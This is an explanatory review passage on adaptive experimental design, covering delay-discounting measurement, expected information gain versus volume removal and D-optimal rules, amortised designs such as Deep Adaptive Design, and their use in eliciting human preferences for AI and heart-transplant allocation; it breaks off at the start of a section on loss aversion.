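# Adaptive experimental design for eliciting human values for AI

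## Measuring preferences in psychology and for AI

In adaptive experimental design, a computer chooses each question in an experiment or survey based on the answers so far. Psychologists use it to measure traits such as patience and risk aversion from a few choices. Computer scientists now use closely related methods to learn what people want AI systems to do, such as how a program that allocates donor hearts should weigh years of life gained against fairness between patients. The two uses share much of their mathematics, but it is much less clear that the methods work as well for AI as they have in psychology.

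### A choice between money now and money later

*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses a "staircase" procedure to measure how much less people value money when they have to wait for it. For example, a person first chooses between $400 now and $800 in a year. If she takes the $400, the immediate offer drops to $200, and if she takes that too, it drops to $100. If she would rather wait than take $100, the immediate sum she values as much as $800 in a year is between $100 and $200, so the next offer is $150. The procedure takes six choices at each of seven delays, from one week to ten years, for a total of 42.

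Psychologists call the trait delay discounting, and they study it in addiction, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, among other conditions. To describe it with one number instead of seven sums of money, they need a formula. The usual one is hyperbolic:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the sum on offer, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed sum is worth to the person today. The discount rate k differs from person to person. It is a *latent parameter*, a number that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from choices. With D in days, $800 in a year is worth $586 today to someone with a k of 0.001, $172 to someone with a k of 0.01, and $21 to someone with a k of 0.1. The woman who took $200 but turned down $100 has a k between about 0.008 and 0.019.

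That inference takes every answer at face value, and people are not so consistent, least of all when two options are about equally attractive. A second formula allows for this *response noise*:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(V_now − V_later)))

The parameter β measures consistency. A person with a k of 0.01 might choose between $150 now and the $800 that she values at $172. If her β is 0.05, she waits 75% of the time. If it is 0.01, she waits 55% of the time, and her answer is hardly more informative than a coin toss. If the immediate offer is only $50, the person with a β of 0.05 almost always waits. The two formulas together make up a *choice model*, which gives the probability of each answer for a person with given parameters.

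Bayes' theorem then turns answers into estimates. Suppose, for simplicity, that β is 0.05 and that k can only be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Each value is equally likely at the start, and these starting probabilities are called the *prior*. The person then chooses $200 today over $800 in a year. Someone with the lowest k would almost never do that, someone with the middle value would do it 80% of the time, and someone with the highest would nearly always do it. The updated probabilities, called the *posterior*, are roughly 0, 45% and 55%. Offering $400 today in the next question would reveal little, since both of the remaining types would take it. Offering $100 would distinguish them. If she waits for the $800, the probability of the middle value rises to 98%.

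*Adaptive design optimization* (ADO) automates that reasoning. Before each trial, the computer searches the possible offers for the one with the greatest *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the parameters. It presents that offer, updates the probabilities based on the person's answer, and uses the posterior as the prior for the next trial. In the version that Ahn and colleagues tested, the later reward stayed at $800 while the algorithm chose both the delay and the immediate sum, so it could move to any possible offer, whereas a staircase can only move to a neighbouring one. They compared the two methods mainly by *test-retest reliability*, how closely two measurements of the same person agree, and ADO reached high reliability in far fewer choices. Reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, but accuracy can't be checked directly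 because no one knows a person's real discount rate.

### Where the method came from

*A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (Kim, Pitt and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of choosing observations by their expected information to statisticians of the 1950s and 1960s, beginning with Dennis Lindley in 1956. Computers later made this approach practical. The Bayesian branch of that work is called *Bayesian experimental design* and includes adaptive design optimization (ADO). Machine-learning researchers arrived at essentially the same technique, called *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples or comparisons for people to label.

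Adaptive testing developed separately in education. Burr, Gale and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of adaptive testing and its application to medical education*, start with Alfred Binet's intelligence test, in which a psychologist guessed the candidate's ability, picked a starting set of items and chose later items based on the answers. In 1968 Frederick Lord set out rules for a computer to do the same in the Graduate Record Examination, the American test for entry to postgraduate study. A modern adaptive exam tries to choose items that the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. It relies on item response theory, which relates a candidate's ability to the probability of success on each item, much as a choice model relates k to the probability of waiting.

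In the study of perception, Tom Cornsweet described the staircase method in 1962, and later researchers replaced its fixed steps with Bayesian updating. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* gives one reason to do so: a staircase works well when a single parameter varies between people, but may not cover a wide enough range of responses to estimate two.

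ADO comes from Jay Myung, Mark Pitt and Daniel Cavagnaro's group at Ohio State University. Their 2009 paper, *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, reported its first use outside simulation. They wanted to choose between theories, not yet to measure individuals, and tested whether memory for a list of words fades along a power curve, an exponential or a hyperbola. In each of four experiments, five people took the memory test in turn, and after each person the algorithm reset the three delays at which it tested recall. Two of the experiments strongly favoured the power curve, and the other two were inconclusive.

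The group and its collaborators went on to apply the method to vision, risky choice and delay discounting. Kim and colleagues added a way to build a new participant's prior from earlier participants' data, so that even the first question can be a good one. They credit the surge of interest in the field largely to fast computing, because the algorithm has to evaluate many candidate questions between trials. *Optimizing the Design of an Experiment using the ADOpy Package* (Myung, Pitt and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free Python package for the method with three built-in tasks, including delay discounting.

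### Why AI developers face a similar problem

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to design experiments carefully. Collecting data takes money and participants' time, and people bring different strategies and priorities to the same task, which a model has to capture as parameters. Both reasons also apply to anyone who wants an AI system to follow human wishes.

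The best-known case is the training of chatbots, in which people see two responses and pick the better one. This *pairwise comparison* has the same form as the choice between $200 now and $800 later. Developers fit a *reward model* to many such judgements so that it can score new responses in place of the human judges, then train the chatbot to score well. An error in the reward model can affect every response the chatbot learns to give, whereas an error in one student's estimated discount rate affects a single data point in a study.

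It is also unclear whether the comparisons measure values or only preferences. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on AI value alignment. In that review, 82% of the papers treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Inferring a trait from choices is more direct in delay discounting, since both the choices and the trait concern money and time.

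A study of heart transplants comes closer to the way psychologists measure preferences. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two hypothetical versions of the American allocation system, each described by six outcomes. In one comparison, option B brings 10.4 extra years of life per donor heart, against 9.7 for option A, and better survival on the waiting list, but it gives transplants to 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 62.6% under option A. The *utility function*, a formula for how good a person considers each option, is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, and the weights are the latent parameters. The algorithm is a form of active learning but not ADO. It tracks which weights and outcome profiles the answers have not yet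 ruled out, rather than assigning probabilities, and chooses comparisons that shrink this set.

| | Money now or later (Ahn and colleagues) | Heart allocation (Zilberstein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A sum today, or $800 after a delay | Two sets of six outcomes for a transplant system |
| Latent parameters | Discount rate k and consistency β | Six weights that add up to one |
| Noise | Any answer can occur; errors are likelier when the values are close | Answers may be wrong within a set margin; "too close to call" is allowed |
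| Adaptive questions per person | 20 or 42 | 17 to 74, about 40 on average |
| Whom the options affect | The respondent, hypothetically | Patients on the waiting list |
| Use of the estimate | To describe one person | To set the goal of an allocation policy, after averaging 26 people |

The core of the method carries over to AI. Researchers still have a formula with a few unknown numbers, a limit of a few dozen questions, and answers that are sometimes inconsistent. The limit is a real constraint, since participants who abandoned the heart survey did so after about eight comparisons on average.

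The choice of utility formula matters more with six outcomes than with one trait. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if a designer assumes only that more of a good outcome is never worse, finding the best compromise between even two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. If utility is a weighted sum, the minimum number of questions for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, which is manageable for six. But a weighted sum can't represent someone who cares about fairness only once survival is good enough, and a chatbot's reward model is usually a large neural network with far more than six weights.

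Eliciting values for AI can also mean asking people what would be right for others, rather than what they want for themselves. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) describe a survey question about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. The other has no dependents, has waited one year and works longer hours. Both would gain 25 years of life. A respondent may never have considered how many years of waiting one dependent is worth, whereas most adults have had some practice at trading money against time.

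It is also not obvious which question an AI developer should ask. Zilberstein and colleagues object to surveys like the kidney one because they ask about single decisions, which are means, when the developer needs to know which results people want from the system as a whole. Their alternative is difficult in another way, because respondents have to keep six national statistics in mind at once.

Psychologists mostly want to know how people differ, so averaging over participants would discard what they are trying to measure. An allocation system can have only one policy, so someone has to combine the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues take the mean of the individual weights and note that other rules are possible. The mean doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. Transplant rates for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons received an average weight of 0.10, with a standard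 deviation across people of 0.16. With 26 respondents, the standard error of that average is about 0.03. Recruiting more people would reduce it, but asking each person more questions would barely change it. Adaptive questioning reduces the number of questions each person needs to answer, so it is less useful when the goal is a group average, although shorter surveys do make it cheaper to recruit more respondents.

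### What the efficiency depends on

An adaptive procedure asks fewer questions by skipping those whose answers it can already predict. The predictions are good only if the choice model is roughly correct, the person's preferences stay the same from one question to the next, and the answers are sincere.

Ahn and colleagues attribute part of their success to having a simple two-parameter formula that fits discounting choices reasonably well. If no parameter values make the assumed model match how a person really answers, the problem is called *model misspecification*. It can harm any analysis, but a fixed questionnaire still provides a spread of answers to which someone can later fit a better formula, while an adaptive one has mainly asked questions chosen using the wrong formula. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* concentrates on designs that researchers fix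 in advance, partly because misspecification could do more damage in adaptive experiments. The choice model also includes an assumption about noise, meaning how often and where people slip, and that assumption can be wrong too.

The worked example with three discount rates shows how unstable preferences can mislead an adaptive survey. A single answer reduced the probability of the most patient type to below one in a hundred million. If the woman is that type, but took the $200 while still making up her mind or because she misread the screen, the procedure has nearly ruled out the right value. The updated probabilities also give no reason to offer her $400, the question that would make that value probable again. This matters because people's first answers can be less reliable than their later ones. Keswani and colleagues point to psychological research in which people's choices in the first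 few moral dilemmas can look inconsistent, and an adaptive survey uses those early choices to select its next questions.

Participants in laboratory experiments rarely have a reason to misstate their preferences. The students in the discounting experiment chose between imaginary sums and received course credit whatever they answered, so they gained nothing by pretending to be more patient than they were. Respondents to a survey that will shape transplant policy may have a reason to answer untruthfully, because a hospital or a patients' group may have a stake in the weights. Economists call a procedure *incentive compatible* if respondents do best by answering truthfully, and choosing the most informative questions does not ensure that they do.

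Adaptive exams face a mild form of this problem. Burr and colleagues explain that these exams do not let candidates change earlier answers because a candidate who receives an easier item can infer that her last answer was wrong. The problem is milder than in preference elicitation because candidates cannot fake knowledge they lack, while anyone can overstate how much they care about waiting times. Keswani and colleagues list three assumptions behind active learning for moral preferences: stable preferences, the right class of model and limited noise. Their simulated respondents change their minds, follow rules that the model cannot represent and answer erratically, but none of them tries to mislead.

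## Theory: how the next question is chosen

### The loop and what it maximises

*Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023) describes ADO as a loop. The experimenter first supplies a choice model, a prior and a list of questions the computer may ask. On each pass, the computer scores every question by its expected information gain, asks the one with the highest score and uses the answer to update the probabilities. The experiment ends when the questions run out or the estimate is precise enough.

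Scoring the questions requires a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*, which is measured in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over all the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.08 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. Three equally likely discount rates have 1.58 bits.

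The expected information gain (EIG) of a question x is the entropy of the parameters now, minus their average entropy after the answer:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y | x) H(θ | y, x)

Here θ stands for the parameters and y for an answer, and p(y | x) is the predicted probability of that answer, averaged over the prior. To use this version directly, the computer would have to work out a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. There is a shortcut. The formula is the same as the average of log₂ [p(θ | y, x) / p(θ)], which measures how much an answer raises the probability of the true parameter value. By Bayes' theorem, that ratio equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x), and splitting the logarithm in two gives:

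EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ_θ p(θ) H(y | θ, x)

H(y | x) is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The sum is the average entropy the answer would still have if the person's parameters were known, which is the response noise. Subtracting it leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those parameters. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) call the first quantity the robot's uncertainty and the second the human's uncertainty. The best questions are ones the person can answer without hesitation but whose answers the computer can't predict.

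Sloman and colleagues point out that the same formula can also be read as the average distance an answer would move the posterior from the prior. Both the distance and the average are calculated from the assumed model, so a high score means a large expected change in beliefs. That change is only guaranteed to be in the right direction on average if the model and prior are right. The formula also works when the unknown is a theory instead of a parameter, as in the experiments on how memory fades.

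### A worked example

This example uses the same three equally likely discount rates k as before: 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per day. The computer can offer her a choice between a sum now and $100 in 30 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 30k) dollars to her today. Her choices follow the logistic formula with a slope β of 0.2 per dollar, so she waits 88% of the time if waiting is worth $10 more to her than the immediate sum.

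| k | Value today of $100 in 30 days | Chance she waits if offered $50 | Chance she waits if offered $99 | Posterior if she turns down $50 | Posterior if she takes $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $97.09 | 99.99% | 40.6% | 49.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | $76.92 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | $25.00 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

If the offer is $50, the average chance of waiting is 66.7%, and the entropy of the predicted answer is 0.918 bits. Very little of that is noise, because if the discount rate were known, the entropy would be 0.001, 0.042 or 0.058 bits for the three rates, an average of 0.034. The expected information gain is 0.918 − 0.034, or about 0.88 bits.

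An offer of $99 yields much less information. The average chance of waiting is only 13.9%, so the answer is fairly predictable, with an entropy of 0.582 bits. The most patient type also finds the two options almost equal, so her answer has 0.974 bits of noise. Subtracting the average noise across types, 0.356 bits, leaves an expected information gain of about 0.23 bits, roughly a quarter of the gain from the $50 offer. Even without noise, a question with two answers could yield at most 0.918 bits here, because three equally likely values can't be divided into equal halves.

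The first version of the formula gives the same result for the $50 offer. The uncertainty about k starts at 1.585 bits and falls to 1.029 bits if she waits or 0.043 bits if she takes the money. The average of those two values, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.701 bits, so the expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.88 bits.

If she takes the $50, the algorithm has nearly identified her discount rate. If she chooses to wait, it still has to tell the two lower rates apart. With a delay of 30 days, the best immediate offer is around $87, halfway between what the delayed $100 is worth at each rate. Those values are only $20 apart, so she will often choose the option worth less to her, and the question yields just 0.48 bits of information. With a delay of 316 days, the $100 is worth $76 at the lowest rate and $24 at the middle rate, and offering $50 now as the alternative yields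 0.95 bits. It therefore helps to let the algorithm choose the delay as well as the immediate sum.

### Other rules for choosing a question

*Volume removal* was a popular rule in robotics when Bıyık and colleagues wrote their paper. It picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the set of possible parameters, and its score works out as:

1 − Σ_y p(y | x)²

The score depends only on the predicted answer. It is highest when the two answers are equally likely, and it makes no difference whether half of all possible respondents would firmly choose A and the other half B, or whether every one of them would toss a coin. In the discounting example, the two rules disagree about which question is best:

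| Question | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average noise | Expected information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 now or $100 in 30 days | 0.918 | 0.034 | 0.884 | 0.444 |
| $77 now or $100 in 30 days | 1.000 | 0.376 | 0.624 | 0.500 |
| $99 now or $100 in 30 days | 0.582 | 0.356 | 0.226 | 0.240 |
| $100 in 30 days or $100 in 30 days | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

Volume removal ranks $77 above $50, although the person with the middle discount rate is almost indifferent at $77. It also gives the highest possible score to a choice between two identical rewards, which reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always a global optimum of volume removal and a global minimum of information gain. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another question before it finds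 one with identical options. Even then, the options may be too similar. For example, a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate may consider any speed up to 10 metres per second and ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

The researchers compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, each with 100 randomly generated respondents. Information gain learned faster in all four and produced fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions. An "about equal" button helped volume removal, but information gain still did better. The researchers then tested both rules on people, using 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order. Fifteen people answered for two of the simulated tasks, and 12 answered for a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In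 the two tasks where the researchers checked, people also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage in the same four environments.

The human study is small, and the researchers first asked participants to rank the task's features to encourage consistent answers. The simulated respondents made errors according to the same formula that the algorithm assumed. Still, the case against volume removal doesn't depend on those results, because the flaw is in volume removal's own formula.

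*D-optimal design* comes from classical statistics. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, presents it for pairwise comparisons in which each option has a list of features and its utility is a weighted sum of them. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of:

log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

Here x is the difference between the two options' features, Σ describes the current uncertainty about the weights, and p is the predicted chance of choosing one option over the other. The term xᵀΣx is large if the options differ on features whose weights are still uncertain, and p(1 − p) is largest when both options are predicted to be equally likely choices. Identical options score zero because x is zero. The rule is meant to shrink the volume of the region of plausible weights. Related rules minimise the average variance of the weights (A-optimal) or the uncertainty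 in the least certain direction (E-optimal).

D-optimal design is quick to calculate, and the course also applies it to comparisons of chatbot responses. But it uses a single best estimate of the weights, whereas information gain averages over the whole posterior. D-optimal design is therefore least reliable at the start, when the estimate is little more than a guess.

Early on, a question can be easy for the person and still follow the rule in adaptive exams, which is to choose items that a candidate has a 50% chance of getting right. The computer can assign equal probability to both answers while the person is sure of theirs, as with the $50 offer. Later, when only similar parameter values remain, any question that separates them has to fall close to the person's point of indifference, so information gain postpones the hard questions but can't always avoid them. Exam items have a further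 limitation, because in the simplest exam model they differ only in difficulty, and the examiner can't sharpen an item in the way that a longer delay sharpens a choice about money.

The heart-transplant algorithm of Zilberstein and colleagues, which rules out weights instead of assigning them probabilities, begins with a *cutting-plane method*. If a person prefers outcome x to outcome y, her weights w must satisfy w · (x − y) ≥ 0, and this inequality cuts off part of the region of possible weights along a plane. The algorithm finds a central point in the remaining region and constructs two outcomes that someone with those weights would value equally. It makes the outcomes differ in the direction where the region appears widest, so that either answer removes a large piece. It also keeps them a fixed distance apart so that they don't become nearly identical.

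To allow for errors in the answers, the algorithm moves each cut back by a set margin. If every answer is right to within that margin, the size of the final region puts a firm limit on the error in the estimated weights, which a Bayesian posterior can't do. But an answer that is wrong by more than the margin can permanently exclude the true weights, whereas a Bayesian method would only make them less probable.

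All of these rules are designed to learn the parameters. Someone who only has to pick one of five policies may not need to know them, since quite different weights can favour the same policy. Under *minimax regret*, which Zilberstein and colleagues included in their comparison, questions continue until no set of weights consistent with the answers would make the chosen option much worse than the best available. The researchers wanted the weights themselves because the set of feasible transplant policies will change, and small regret among the current options doesn't guarantee small regret once the options change.

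### One question ahead or a whole sequence

ADO picks the question that is best for the next step and ignores the steps after it. Statisticians call such a method greedy or myopic. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example where this gives a worse result. A planner has to place two breakpoints on a line from 0 to 1 so that the three segments are as equal as possible. The best place for a single breakpoint is 1/2, so a greedy planner puts the first one there and the second at 1/4 or 3/4. A planner who considers both breakpoints from the start chooses 1/3 and 2/3.

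In the discounting example, the greedy method loses almost nothing by not planning ahead. Its choice of $50 now, followed by the 316-day question if she waits, brings at least 1.52 of the 1.58 bits available, so no two-question plan could improve on it by more than 0.07 bits. Bıyık and colleagues offer a more general guarantee. Answers to different questions partly overlap, so each extra question tends to add less information than the one before. From this they conclude that a greedy sequence reaches a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence if it is ln(1/ε) times as long. To get 95% of the information in the best ten questions, a greedy method needs at most 30. The guarantee is loose, and the classical theorem behind it applies to choosing a fixed set of items, not to questions that depend on earlier answers.

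They use the same property of diminishing returns to decide when to stop. The robot stops when even the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the burden of asking it, such as the respondent's time. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of that time.

The other problem with the standard loop is speed. Between questions, the computer has to update the posterior and then search for the best next question, and Foster and colleagues say that this is too slow for live use unless the model is unusually simple. Models of delay discounting are simple enough, but they give a survey of political opinions as a harder case, where participants wouldn't put up with long pauses.

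*Deep Adaptive Design* trains a neural network, called a *policy*, before the experiment begins. The policy takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question in milliseconds. To train it, the computer draws a simulated person from the prior, uses the network to choose a question, generates an answer from the choice model, and repeats the last two steps until the experiment ends. It then scores the whole sequence and adjusts the network to raise the score. After many simulated experiments, the researchers stop training the network and use it with real people.

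The scoring relies on a theorem in the paper that the expected information from a whole experiment equals the sum of the expected gains at each step. The computer can therefore score a policy by its final result without calculating posteriors along the way, and the network can learn to ask a question that yields little at once but prepares for a better one. The exact score is still too hard to compute, so Foster and colleagues instead measure how much better the simulated person's true parameters explain her answers than L other parameter values drawn from the prior. This measure never overstates the expected information, but it can't exceed log(L + 1), which is 10 bits for 1,023 alternatives.

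The network's output also doesn't depend on the order of earlier answers. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their model, the best policy doesn't depend on it either. This is reasonable for a stable trait, but less so for a person who is still making up her mind, because her latest answers may deserve more weight.

*Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in a fixed network. Training cannot prepare it for every possible series of answers, and the number of possible series grows with each question. It also relies on the model twice, first to simulate answers and then to judge how informative they are. If real people answer differently from simulated ones, the network may face a series of answers unlike any in its training.

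*Step-DAD* starts with the same kind of network but pauses one or more times during the experiment. At each pause, the computer calculates the posterior from the person's real answers and trains the network further on simulated people drawn from that posterior. Hedman and colleagues show that the total information splits into what was gathered before the pause and what is expected afterwards, so given the early answers, the best plan for the rest doesn't depend on how the earlier questions were chosen. They report better designs than with a fixed network, and more robustness to unexpected data, for much less computation than the standard loop. However, the further training still uses the original choice model, so it can correct a network that was poorly trained for this person but can't fix errors in how the model describes her choices.

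Policies trained in advance have since become the norm in research on Bayesian experimental design, but the evidence that they beat simpler methods is mixed. In *TESTBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the largest controlled comparison so far, and no method did best on every task. A well-tuned set of questions fixed in advance did surprisingly well on several popular tasks, which they suggest makes those tasks poor tests for comparing methods. They also found that networks like the one in *Deep Adaptive Design* improved substantially when given the number of the current question as an extra input. Some reported differences between methods may therefore come from such implementation details. There is little reason to expect planning ahead to help much with a simple trait like patience, since the greedy method already gets most of the available information.

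### How many questions are enough

Adaptive questioning is attractive mainly because the number of questions can grow only with the logarithm of the desired precision. If each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 10 questions can identify one possibility among 1,024, and 20 can identify one among a million. Seven questions are enough to find a person's indifference point to within $1 on a $100 scale, provided that she never makes a mistake.

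*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) extends this to utilities that are weighted sums. For d weights that add up to one, the algorithm does a binary search on each weight in turn, constructing pairs of options that cut the remaining range roughly in half. Without noise, it needs on the order of d log(√d / ε) questions to get within a distance ε of the true weights. Halving ε adds about one question per weight.

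In *passive learning*, by contrast, the pairs come from an outside source. The number of random comparisons needed to predict a person's other choices then grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than log(1/ε), and recovering the weights may be impossible. For example, if one option in every pair is better in all respects, everyone gives the same answers whatever their weights. An algorithm that constructs its own questions can avoid such pairs. The advantage shrinks if the algorithm can only select from a given pool, and Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that active learning doesn't always bring this improvement for weighted sums.

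Binary search quickly reaches questions on which the person is nearly indifferent, and she answers those least reliably. To compensate, Ge and colleagues ask each question many times and take the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows with 1 / (p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the two options differ in utility by about ε/√d. For example, with six weights and a target of ε = 0.05, a respondent might make choices that follow a logistic curve with a slope of 10 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. She would almost never choose the worst possible option over the best, but for the finest distinctions p₀ is only 0.556, and the factor is about 320. With a slope of 1, it is about 32,000. Nobody would answer the same question 320 times, and a person who remembers her first answer would probably just repeat it, so the repetitions would add little information.

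The money example shows the same limit without repeated questions. The Stanford course uses *Fisher information*, which measures how much one observation reveals about a parameter and sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. With a slope of 0.2 per dollar, each choice adds at most 0.01 to the Fisher information about the person's indifference point. The standard error after n choices is therefore at least 10/√n dollars, which is $2 after 25 choices and $1 after 100. An error-free respondent would have needed seven choices. Adaptive questioning gets close to the indifference point quickly, but after that it has to average out the noise like any other method, and halving the error takes four times as many questions.

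Noise can also be useful if it follows a known formula, because the frequency of "wrong" answers then shows how strongly a person prefers one option. Ge and colleagues show that with logistic noise and sufficiently varied pairs, even passive learning can recover the weights, which it can't always do from perfect answers. If the noise formula is wrong, however, carelessness is mistaken for weak preference.

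Zilberstein and colleagues use a counting argument to derive a lower limit on the number of questions any algorithm needs for weighted sums. For a given ε, there are about (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights, up to a constant, that are so far apart that no single estimate is within ε of two of them. If each question allows three answers (A, B or "too close to call"), Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different series of answers. If there are fewer series than sets of weights, two people with clearly different weights must give identical answers, and the algorithm's estimate will be wrong for at least one of them. Q therefore has to be at least of the order d log(1/ε). For six weights and an ε of 0.05, setting 3^Q equal to (1/ε)^(d−1) gives about 14 questions, ignoring the constant.

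The binary search of Ge and colleagues comes close to that limit when answers are perfect. Zilberstein and colleagues' cutting planes have no such guarantee and can stall when the target is very precise, so they follow the cuts with a second procedure, *sieving*. It starts from a long list of candidate weights, has the person rank a small random sample through comparisons, and eliminates every candidate that the ranking shows to be inferior. Each round removes at least half of the list on average. The guaranteed number of questions grows roughly with d² log²(1/ε), which is well above the lower limit.

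In simulations with six weights and error-free answers, random questions failed to reach the target within 250 comparisons. Sieving alone took more than 100 for precise targets, and cutting planes alone took up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer comparisons, nearly matching binary search. With noisy answers, binary search deteriorated the most, although it is close to the theoretical minimum when answers are perfect, and the combined method had 30% less error.

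The bounds also depend on utility being a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially when utility is only *monotone* (more of a good outcome is never worse). Their proof uses outcomes that are good in exactly half of d respects and bad in the other half. None of them is better than another in every respect, so monotonicity allows a person to approve of any selection of them, and her opinion of one can't be used to infer her opinion of another. To find an outcome that two people both approve of, or to establish that there is none, an algorithm may need a number of questions proportional to the number of these outcomes. There are 20 for d = 6, 252 for d = 10, and 184,756 for d = 20.

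This is a worst case that requires an exact optimum and treats people's approval of an outcome as all or nothing. Real preferences are probably more regular, and an algorithm can exploit any regularity that the designer is willing to assume. Assuming that preferences follow a weighted sum is a very strong assumption, because it lets an answer about one pair of outcomes count as evidence about every other pair. Most of the reduction in the number of questions comes from this assumption, and the choice of the next question can only make good use of it.

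## Experiments and surveys measuring risk and time preferences

### Patience in students, patients and online workers

The most detailed evidence that adaptive questions save time with real people comes from three experiments by Ahn and colleagues. In the first, 58 students at Ohio State University visited the laboratory twice, about a month apart. On each visit they completed two ADO sessions and two staircase sessions of 42 choices each, and the researchers varied which method came first. Repeating each method on the same day let the researchers measure how consistent its results were before a student's patience had time to change.

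The second experiment repeated a single visit with 35 patients in treatment for substance use disorders. The third recruited 808 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They completed two ADO sessions in a row, each with 20 choices, and no staircase session.

The researchers measured reliability with the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which is 1 only if both estimates are the same for every person. An ordinary correlation can be perfect even if everyone's estimate has risen. They recalculated the coefficient as the choices accumulated to find how many choices each method needed to reach 0.9.

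| Group | Highest reliability, ADO / staircase | Choices needed to reach 0.9, ADO / staircase | Posterior spread of log k, ADO / staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | 0.961 / 0.903 | 7 / not reached in 42 | 0.122 / 0.413 |
| Students, second visit | 0.982 / 0.946 | 6 / 39 | 0.098 / 0.537 |
| Patients | 0.973 / 0.892 | 11 / 27 | 0.073 / 0.371 |
| Online workers | 0.965 / not tested | 11 / not tested | 0.339 / not tested |

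The last column is the standard deviation of the posterior. If the estimate of k is 0.01, the range one standard deviation either side is 0.0089 to 0.0113 when the standard deviation is 0.122, and 0.0066 to 0.0151 when it is 0.413.

Two of the staircase entries are inconsistent. The staircase scored 0.903 on the students' first visit but is listed as never reaching 0.9, and it peaked at 0.892 with the patients but is listed as reaching 0.9 after 27 choices. It evidently ended up close to 0.9 in both cases, so the counts depend on the exact threshold. ADO also does much better at other thresholds. On the students' two visits, it reached 0.8 after 2 and 3 choices, compared with 24 and 33 for the staircase. It reached 0.95 after 24 and 8 choices, while the staircase never did.

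The order of the staircase questions explains part of this lead. The staircase has six choices at each delay, so the seventh choice is only the first at the second delay. It was designed to map a person's indifference points, not to estimate k as quickly as possible. After all 42 choices, the gap in reliability is much smaller, at 0.04 to 0.08.

The researchers also excluded 71 of the 808 online workers whose answers looked highly inconsistent, meaning that their posterior spread was more than two standard deviations above the group's average. Dropping the noisiest respondents is common in laboratory work and tends to raise reliability, but it is harder to justify in a survey meant to represent everyone's values.

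### What a month does to the advantage

Ahn and colleagues compared the students' results across two visits. ADO's test-retest reliability settled at around 0.8 within 10 choices, while the staircase method's reliability varied more and stayed below 0.8.

A rough calculation suggests that better questions could raise the correlation between the two visits only slightly above 0.8. Measurement noise lowers this correlation by a factor of about √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities within each visit. For ADO this factor is √(0.961 × 0.982), or 0.97, so even a perfect measurement would have given only about 0.82. The rest of the disagreement comes from changes in the students' answers over the month. The same calculation predicts about 0.76 for the staircase, which fits the reported result. Over a month, ADO's advantage is mainly that it reaches a similar correlation with far fewer questions.

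A fixed questionnaire gets close to that ceiling. Ahn and colleagues cite correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 for a 27-item questionnaire that college students took twice, 5 or 57 weeks apart. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different students and may use different measures of agreement. Still, a researcher with time for 27 questions may gain little from an adaptive procedure.

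### DOSE and attitudes to losses

Economists have taken the same approach to the general public. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, call their version *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation* (DOSE). Like ADO, it asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They used it to measure *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In their formula, a gain or loss of x dollars has the value:

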